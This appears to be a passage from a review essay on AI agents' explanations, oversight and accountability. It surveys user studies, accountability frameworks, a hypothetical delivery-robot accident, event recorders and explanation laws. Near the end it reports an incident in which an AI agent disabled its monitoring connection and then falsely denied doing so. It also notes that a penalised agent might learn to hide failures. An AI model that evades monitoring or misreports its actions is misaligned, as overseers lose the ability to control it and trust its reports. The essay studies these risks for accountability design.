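If an explanation helps because of its content, replacing it with an irrelevant one should remove the benefit. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) applies this test to a prediction task in which people judged how large a model's error was. Everyone saw the input data, scores for each feature's influence and some measures of the model's performance. Some people also read an explanation of the case in front of them, while others unknowingly read one that a language model had written for a different case.

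| Written explanation | Correct judgments | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| For a different case | 45.8% | 3.90 |
| For this case | 47.9% | 3.95 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. The relevant explanations raised confidence significantly (p = 0.002), while the increase from the irrelevant ones fell just short of significance (p = 0.051). The two kinds did not differ significantly. This suggests that people become more confident partly because there is an explanation at all, though the increase was small. The experiment can't rule out a useful effect on accuracy, because its estimate of how the relevant explanations changed the odds of a correct judgment ranges from about a third lower to more than twice as high.

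Some explanations help people tell when an AI is right or wrong. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that link a chatbot's claims to the analysis behind them. With the citations, people tended to judge correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than they did without any explanation. One likely reason is that a citation gives people something to check. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations increased how often people rightly followed or overruled an AI's advice, but only by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another.

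### Catching an agent's mistakes

People often miss an agent's mistakes while feeling confident in its work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. People missed the defect in 43 of 71 such tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The experiment didn't vary the explanations, so it doesn't show whether explanations would reduce the problem.

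Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried to make an agent's errors easier to find. The agent searched the web to answer questions, and people judged whether its answers were correct. The usual display listed the agent's steps, and a new one added a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each.

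The 12 participants correctly judged 37 of 48 answers with the new display and 35 of 48 with the old one. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the new display and 3.64 with the old. The checklist may have contributed to this, because it showed a green tick beside any requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met. With so few participants, the results are tentative, but they suggest that a clearer account of an agent's work can also make its errors more convincing.

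A larger experiment had better results. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) analysed the choices of 280 people who corrected an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. After each round of corrections, the software proposed a new version of the agent, which could be better or worse than the old one. Most participants watched the two versions side by side and chose which to keep. Some saw them on the board they had just used for corrections, some on a random board, and some on the board where the two versions' scores differed most.

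When the new version was worse overall, people who saw the board with the biggest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the board they had been correcting chose correctly 42.0% of the time, presumably because the new version often looked fine on that board. But the two groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations (4.90 and 4.98 out of 7), and the second group gave higher ratings for how well they could see the effect of their corrections.

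This is good evidence that a well-chosen comparison can help people reject a worse agent, although the explanations were demonstrations, not sentences. The method would be harder to use outside the experiment, because the software found the most revealing board by using the game's rules to score both versions. If software had a similar way to score what its user valued, it could reject the worse version itself. In practice, the software would have to look for situations where the two versions behave differently and let the user decide which behaviour is better.

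### Why findings on length conflict

People who rated human-written explanations of driving generally preferred longer ones, and Winikoff and Sidorenko found that explanations with a single factor were too short. The 82 participants in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) preferred explanations with plenty of information. But in two of the six scenarios in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, people who read full explanations were less confident that the agent had acted correctly than people who read none.

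The conflict comes partly from the measures, because people still preferred the full explanation in both of those scenarios. But people don't always prefer more information. Many of Amitai and colleagues' participants ranked the combined explanation last.

Tests of understanding suggest that more information can help if it adds something different. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), people with no background in AI were shown a map of what influenced an agent, a chart of the rewards it expected, both or neither. Those who saw both described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. According to the paper, too much information can overwhelm people, and the study also found that different situations call for different explanations.

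Who wrote the explanation may matter too. People wrote the driving explanations, whereas software used rules to select the factors in the robot and drone explanations. People usually add a detail because it seems relevant, so extra length may be more useful in explanations they write. Researchers could test this by comparing short and long explanations from both sources.

The listener's knowledge of the task is a less convincing reason for the loss of confidence. Most people know how to make pancakes and few have worked with rescue drones, but confidence fell in one scenario of each kind. The action being explained seems to matter more, because the same people preferred full explanations of some actions and short ones of others. Whether the extra sentences answer the listener's question is probably more important than how many there are.

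### Trust that the agent deserves

Explanations that raise people's trust in an agent are a success only if the agent deserves that trust. When an agent is making a mistake, a good explanation should lower people's confidence. An experiment in which the agent is always right therefore can't show whether explanations helped people understand the agent or only persuaded them.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) included wrong answers for this reason. High-school graduates received eight difficult science and maths problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. They earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. Each of five groups of 25 people received a different kind of explanation. The figures for wrong answers in the table can be calculated from the other two columns.

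| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

When people saw arguments for and against the AI's answers, they accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones than they did with no explanation, which is what an explanation should achieve. The overall acceptance rate was 57.3% in both cases, so the researchers would have missed this effect if they had measured only that rate.

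Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning was persuasive without being informative. Their figures are more favourable, since the reasoning led people to accept many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones. People who saw it were also as accurate overall as those who saw the two-sided arguments. Which is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For someone checking an agent that can delete files, accepting wrong answers should matter more than rejecting right ones. The differences are uncertain because each group had only 25 people.

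A similar test could separate understanding from persuasion for an agent. Suppose a household robot announces each action before taking it, and some of the actions are mistakes. One group gets no explanation, another gets the real explanation, and a third gets an explanation of a different action. People decide whether to stop the robot or let it continue, and earn money for correct decisions. The real explanation works if it leads people to stop more of the mistakes without stopping many more of the good actions, and does this better than the irrelevant one. If both explanations make people stop the robot less often, whether or not it is making a mistake, they are only persuasive. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) measured part of this with an AI writing assistant. It put errors in three of five projects and counted separately how often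 people missed errors and how often they doubted work that had none.

The researchers would also have to choose how often the robot goes wrong, since people are more careful when they expect mistakes. In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming study, people caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for how hard the tasks were. A test in which half of the robot's actions are mistakes could therefore make people look much better at catching them than they would be at home, with a robot that is nearly always right.

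## What explanations must contain when someone has to answer for the outcome

A household robot that is nearly always right will still hurt someone now and then. The injured person will want to know why, but will probably also want someone to pay for the damage and prevent a repeat, and an explanation alone does neither.

### Explaining and answering

In *Is Explanation the Real Key Factor for Innovation?*, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues describe accountability as a relationship between two parties. The account-taker has a legitimate claim to ask what happened, and the account-giver has a duty to reply. The account-giver must also have had some control over what happened and know enough to report on it. An explanation requires neither the claim nor the duty, so a stranger who saw a crash can explain it without owing anyone an answer. A company can also accept the blame for a crash it can't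 explain.

Baldoni and colleagues give the example of a cash machine run by two programs. One deals with the customer, and the other converts the typed amount into a number. If a customer types "one hundred" in letters, the conversion fails. The second program can accurately report that it found a letter where it expected a digit, but it has no information about where the text came from or what the number was for, so it can't fix the problem. The first program can prompt the customer to try again in digits, provided it receives a report of the failure. They conclude that systems need channels for passing such reports to whoever can interpret them and act.

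Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, reviewed how other fields use the term "accountability" and found some agreement on three phases. The account-giver first reports what it did. The account-taker then questions the report, and the account-giver can defend itself. Finally, the account-taker reaches a judgment, which may lead to a penalty, correction of the error, compensation for the victims or changes in procedure to prevent a recurrence. Most experiments on agents' explanations cover only the first phase, because nobody challenges the explanation and the explainer faces no consequences.

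Cranefield and Oren also point out that "account" has two meanings. It can be a record that must be accurate enough for an auditor to check, like a steward's financial accounts, or a story that tries to justify a decision, like a politician's account of a bad one. An accident inquiry needs a record it can check, but a fluent explanation can easily be a story that tries to justify what happened.

### One accident and four people who ask about it

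Suppose a robot is delivering a meal along a pavement. It normally slows down for anything in its way and stays at least a metre from people. The table gives an invented history of an accident.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Three weeks earlier | The robot's maker finds that its camera software often mistakes crouching people for objects, and sends out a correction |
| Two weeks earlier | A manager at the delivery company postpones installing the correction |
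| 18:04 | A dispatcher switches the robots to busy mode, which lets them pass objects at full speed with 20 cm to spare |
| 18:31:07 | The software labels a woman tying her shoe as a litter bin, with 62% confidence |
| 18:31:08 | The robot heads for the gap between her and a wall instead of waiting |
| 18:31:10 | She stands up, and the robot hits her and breaks her ankle |

Four people might ask why the robot hit her, and each needs a different answer.

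| Who asks | What they need to know | What they can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Passer-by | The robot mistook her for a litter bin, and it won't move again | Confidence scores, software versions and company decisions |
| Dispatcher | Any robot with the old software could do the same tonight | That busy mode was on, since they chose it |
| Engineer | The camera images, the score for each possible label and the routes the robot rejected | Who postponed the correction |
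| Court | Who knew about the fault, who postponed the correction, who chose busy mode and what warnings they had | Most of the sensor data, once an expert has examined it |

A court may need more than this. Winikoff's *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems* lists information that could matter in a civil lawsuit, including how the developers built the system, what they did to reduce risks, and how often and in what situations it fails. Lawyers may also want to know what explanations the system had given its users before an accident.

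An explanation for the dispatcher can rightly leave out busy mode because the dispatcher already knows about it, but a court needs that fact because it shows the dispatcher's part in the accident. A ranking of causes based on simulator replays would give the software version no weight, because every replay would use the same version. That omission doesn't matter to the passer-by, but the correction missing from that version may matter more to a court than anything the robot did that evening.

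Nobody knows at 18:31 who will ask questions later, and no explainer can recover a detail that the robot never stored. The robot should therefore keep a full record and draw short explanations from it, linking each claim to the entries that support it, as some trace-based reports on language-model agents already do. Investigators in this case would need the maker's test results and the delivery company's emails as well as the robot's log, because the first two events in the history happened in offices.

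A full record can take up a lot of storage, and a robot that saves its camera images also saves pictures of everyone it passes. Winikoff mentions methods that store only key information, from which an engineer can reconstruct the program's state at any moment. These methods would reduce the amount of data, but not necessarily the intrusion on bystanders' privacy.

### Whether explanations help people find fault

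A record helps assign responsibility only if people can interpret what comes out of it. Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, tested whether explanations helped people identify who had broken traffic rules. The experiment also appears in Omeiza, Webb and colleagues' *Towards Accountability*.

The 101 participants, all UK residents, looked at 24 driving scenes, each drawn as a series of still pictures, in which a self-driving car turned left or merged with other traffic. Some scenes were uneventful, and others involved a near miss, a collision or an emergency vehicle. Traffic kept to the right, unlike in the UK, and some road signs were new, which reduced the advantage of experienced drivers.

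Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation, which the researchers wrote from templates. In one near miss, the "what" explanation was "We stopped to avoid a collision with the green vehicle." The contrastive, or "why not", explanation was that the car couldn't continue because another vehicle had unexpectedly come out of a side road, where the rule is to give way. A "why" explanation gave reasons for the car's action, and a "what if" explanation gave the outcome of an action.

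Participants then took a quiz on scenes without explanations. Ten questions asked who had or hadn't broken the rules, ten asked what the car would do next, and ten asked which statement best fitted the scene. Each question had four options, so someone guessing would score about 7.5 out of 30.

| Explanation | Average quiz score, out of 30 | Rated quality, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| What | 16.1 | 2.83 |
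| What if | 15.5 | 3.25 |
| Why | 17.8 | 3.83 |
| Why not (contrastive) | 20.2 | 3.34 |

People scored highest overall with contrastive explanations, but Omeiza reports no significant overall advantage over plain "why" explanations. Scores were significantly higher with contrastive explanations on questions about who broke the rules (p = 0.007) and what the car would do next (p = 0.04), and in scenes with emergency vehicles (p < 0.001). The result for predictions would not remain significant after correcting for testing three types of question. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that contrastive explanations help people assign fault, and weaker evidence that they improve understanding in general.

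Naming an alternative may explain only part of the benefit. For near misses and collisions, the plain template required the offence someone had committed, while the contrastive template required an emphatic statement of the rule. A clearly stated rule is easier to apply to a new scene. But for emergency vehicles, both templates required the same content, namely the circumstances and a justification. Contrastive explanations still did much better there, so the contrastive form itself probably helped.

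As in other experiments, people preferred less helpful explanations, rating the plain ones significantly higher than the contrastive ones (p = 0.048). Trust in self-driving cars mostly fell during the experiment, and changes in trust didn't correlate with quiz scores.

Omeiza defined accountability as recognising who had broken a traffic rule, which is only part of what a court must decide. The explanations also favoured the car; the contrastive template for collisions had a slot labelled "state why you are right". The experiment shows that a car's explanations can help people notice other drivers' faults, but not that they can help people notice the car's own.

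### Agents that can be questioned

Cranefield, Oren and Vasconcelos, in *Accountability for Practical Reasoning Agents*, propose requirements for agents that reason with goals and plans, such as BDI agents. An accountable agent should:

- understand what others expect of it, including that it may have to answer for a failure, and plan with this in mind
- keep enough information about its past reasoning to answer questions from a particular party on agreed subjects
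- continue the discussion when someone challenges its beliefs, plans or rules
- change its plans or rules when the discussion shows that it should
- take human values into account if its actions affect people

The goal-tree explanations of belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents meet part of the second requirement. They give reasons for an agent's actions, but they don't determine who is entitled to hear those reasons, and the agent doesn't change afterwards.

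Cranefield and Oren illustrate the whole process with an invented earthquake. A supply robot gives way to a rescue robot on a narrow route, takes a detour and meets an obstacle that isn't on its map. The delivery is hours late, and injured people get worse. The human operator asks the supply robot why it didn't take the direct route, then asks the rescue robot why it was in the way, and accepts that the rescue was more urgent.

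The operator next asks why the supply robot didn't request a new aerial map before the detour. The robot replies that it may request one only if the mission is important and its map is at least a day old. The mission was important, but the map was two hours old. The operator reduces the limit to one hour, sends a large drone with the urgent supplies, and tells the mapping drones to postpone their maintenance checks so they can fly more often.

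A few days later, several mapping drones stop working. The operator's supervisor traces the failures to the missed checks and finds that the operator never consulted a maintenance technician. A new rule now requires this consultation. The same process has therefore traced failures to both a robot's rule and a person's decision. In this case the first remedy caused the next failure, so someone may have to answer for the remedy too.

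The robots in this story answer honestly and can identify the rules they followed. Cranefield and Oren also expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals it must answer for, to avoid penalties. This works only if the agent is designed to avoid them. A delivery robot has no money to lose, so a person or a company has to pay any compensation.

### Recorders, standards and a scoresheet

The IEEE transparency standard P7001 requires an event data recorder for accident investigators, similar to an aircraft's black box. Winikoff proposes a separate recorder for each component of a system, because a component that applies rules needs to store different facts from one that steers. Designers could put the recorder on separate hardware or encrypt its contents to prevent tampering.

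According to Winikoff, an explainer can use the record from such a recorder alone, or also query the original component. After the pavement accident, an engineer could give the camera software the stored image again, along with altered versions, to see what would have made it recognise the woman. Querying the component may require less storage, but the engineer has to use the version that was running that evening, because a newer one might recognise her immediately.

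Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, argue that existing standards don't specify explanations in enough detail. In one example from the IEEE standard, a medical diagnosis system has to provide interactive information about how it works and answer "why" and "what if" questions. The assessment doesn't cover how doctors could know that an answer gives the real reason, or whether they can ask why the system recommended one diagnosis rather than another.

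An assessor using the scoresheet from Winikoff and colleagues records which questions the system can answer, whether its explanations use beliefs, goals or other concepts, and whether they give a level of confidence. The assessor also rates the explanations' reliability as low or high and states what the developers did to ensure it. The researchers tried the scoresheet on six systems, including these five.

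| System | Do explanations match the real reasons? | Who produces them? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT recommending travel activities | No known safeguards | The system |
| Search-and-rescue drones programmed as BDI agents | Yes, they come from the log | The system |
| Service robot with planning software | Yes, they come from the planner | Developers, by hand |
| Taxi system that combines planning and learning | Yes for the planner; no explanations for the learned driving actions | Developers, by hand |
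| Generator of medical images | No explanations of individual images | Nobody |

ChatGPT answered many kinds of question, so a buyer who tested only the range of questions each could answer might have chosen it over the service robot. The scoresheet shows the difference in reliability. Buyers could also use it to set requirements in advance. For example, a city that licenses delivery robots might require the robots to answer contrastive questions reliably without help from the maker's developers.

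Only the scoresheet's creators have tried it so far, and its most important entry is a choice between "low" and "high". Assessors can test that entry by finding two situations in which the system acts differently. If a robot waits for a standing woman but passes a crouching one, and cites the width of the gap both times, it is leaving out the actual reason. The scoresheet doesn't require an event recorder, so a system could score well and still leave investigators without evidence. A licence for delivery robots would need to require both the scoresheet and a recorder.

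### When the answer lies in another component

Winikoff imagines an inquiry into a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian. When the investigator asks why the car didn't stop, it replies that another car was close behind and that it couldn't perform an alternative manoeuvre. Further questions show that it had prioritised avoiding other vehicles because its image software hadn't recognised the pedestrian, who was carrying packages, as a human being. The car's first answer was true but left out the most important failure, which emerged only because the investigator kept asking.

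Winikoff proposes an explainer for each component and a single interface that sends each of the user's questions to an explainer that can answer it. If one component relied on information from a second, the answer refers to the second component so that the next question can go to its explainer. In the pavement accident, the route planner's explainer would answer that the planner left 20 cm around the object, as busy mode allows. It would also refer the investigator to the camera software, which supplied the label "litter bin".

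It isn't always obvious which component a question concerns. If the investigator asks why the robot didn't wait, the explainer has to work out which component could have chosen to wait and what would have made it do so. The recorder may not have stored that option. Several components may also have contributed to a decision that none of them made alone. The explanation for one component can also refer to another that has no explanation available, as it would in the taxi system if the planner's answer depended on the learned part.

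### An explainer with something to lose

The maker of a robot will often supply its explanation software, and may have to pay if the robot was at fault. The software can favour the maker without producing a false sentence. "She stood up suddenly" gives a true cause of the pavement accident. Her action was also unusual and deliberate, and people tend to prefer causes of both kinds. An explainer designed to imitate human explanations might therefore put the victim's action first, even if nobody meant it to.

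A tamper-proof recorder stops people from changing the evidence, but they can still choose which parts to present. Investigators should therefore be able to run other explanation software on the same record and ask their own contrastive questions. The woman's lawyer might ask why the robot left 20 cm rather than a metre, and the answer would point to the wrong label. The delivery company's lawyer might ask why the software labelled her a bin rather than a person, and the answer would point to the maker.

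Cranefield and colleagues want agents to expect penalties for poor performance. If a learning agent is penalised whenever it reports a failure, it could learn to stop reporting them. To prevent this, designers would need to base the penalty on a separate record of what happened, and penalise a false report more heavily than an honest one.

### A false account from a real agent

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an incident from October 2026. An AI agent assigned to migrate a program removed the program's connection to a monitoring system, then told the user it hadn't. OpenAI disclosed the false denial and said it didn't yet have a "satisfying explanation" for why its agents had weakened monitoring.

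Establishing that an agent removed something is much easier than establishing why. OpenAI gave a partial account, in which the agent considered whether to keep the safeguard but treated a routine coding instruction as permission to weaken it. This describes how the agent justified the change but doesn't explain why it read the instruction that way, or why it later denied what it had done.

OpenAI could still partly answer for the incident. It disclosed what happened and said it was making monitoring harder to disable and developing tests for the behaviour. These measures are meant to prevent a repeat, but the company can't be sure they address the cause without knowing what it was. The incident is another reason to keep the recorder beyond the agent's reach.

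### Sharing responsibility between people and agents

Cranefield and Oren use the established term "problem of many hands" for failures where so many parties contributed that it is hard to say who was responsible. They distinguish responsibility for doing a task from responsibility for a failure afterwards. Someone can contribute to a failure without deserving blame for it.

The pavement accident shows why causes alone don't determine who should answer for an outcome. It wouldn't have happened if the manager had installed the correction, if the dispatcher had left busy mode off, or if the software had recognised the woman. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each of these causes a responsibility of 1, but it gives the same value to the woman's decision to tie her shoe, for which nobody would blame her. The probabilistic test for intention wouldn't help either, because it doesn't account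 for beliefs, and this robot had misidentified the woman as a bin.

Baldoni and colleagues' two conditions, control and awareness, are more useful here. The dispatcher controlled busy mode but may not have known about the fault in the camera software. The manager knew about the correction and could have installed it. The maker knew about the fault, and a court would ask how clearly it had warned the delivery company. The robot controlled its movements but had not identified the object in front of it as a person.

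Companies can make these questions easier to answer by assigning responsibilities in advance. Cranefield and Oren describe a common business chart that names several people who may work on an activity but only one who must answer for it. They also describe a protocol by Baldoni and colleagues in which an agent answers only for goals it has explicitly accepted, and can state what resources it needs to achieve them. For example, a delivery robot could state that it needs the corrected camera software to use busy mode safely. If someone switched on busy mode without installing it, the record would show who took the risk.

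### What the law requires

European data-protection law requires reasons for some automated decisions. In one case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its ruling, states that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision.

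According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. This rules out a plausible explanation that doesn't match the real process. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The person can therefore get a readable explanation while a court examines the details behind it.

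Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision that significantly affects them on certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or lending. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as passed in 2024, this right applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for these systems until December 2027 at the latest.

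US state laws on advanced AI mainly require reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The report must describe the incident and state why it counts as critical, but needn't explain why the model acted as it did. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. Such reports can help an agency notice a pattern, but these laws don't let a victim demand the agent's reasons.

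None of these laws would help the woman with the broken ankle much. The European rights cover decisions about a person, such as refusing them credit, and the American laws cover much larger dangers. She would probably have to get the robot's records through an ordinary injury claim, if the company had kept them.

A recommendation by the UK's National Physical Laboratory fits her case better. Omeiza and Kunze, in *2.8 Explainability*, quote it from a Law Commission paper on automated vehicles. The recommendation would allow investigators to query a vehicle's decision-making system after an incident and require key data from before, during and after it. Omeiza and Kunze object that the Law Commission paper gives no comprehensive guide to what the recommendation requires. Omeiza adds that the paper doesn't specify how much detail each kind of listener should get.
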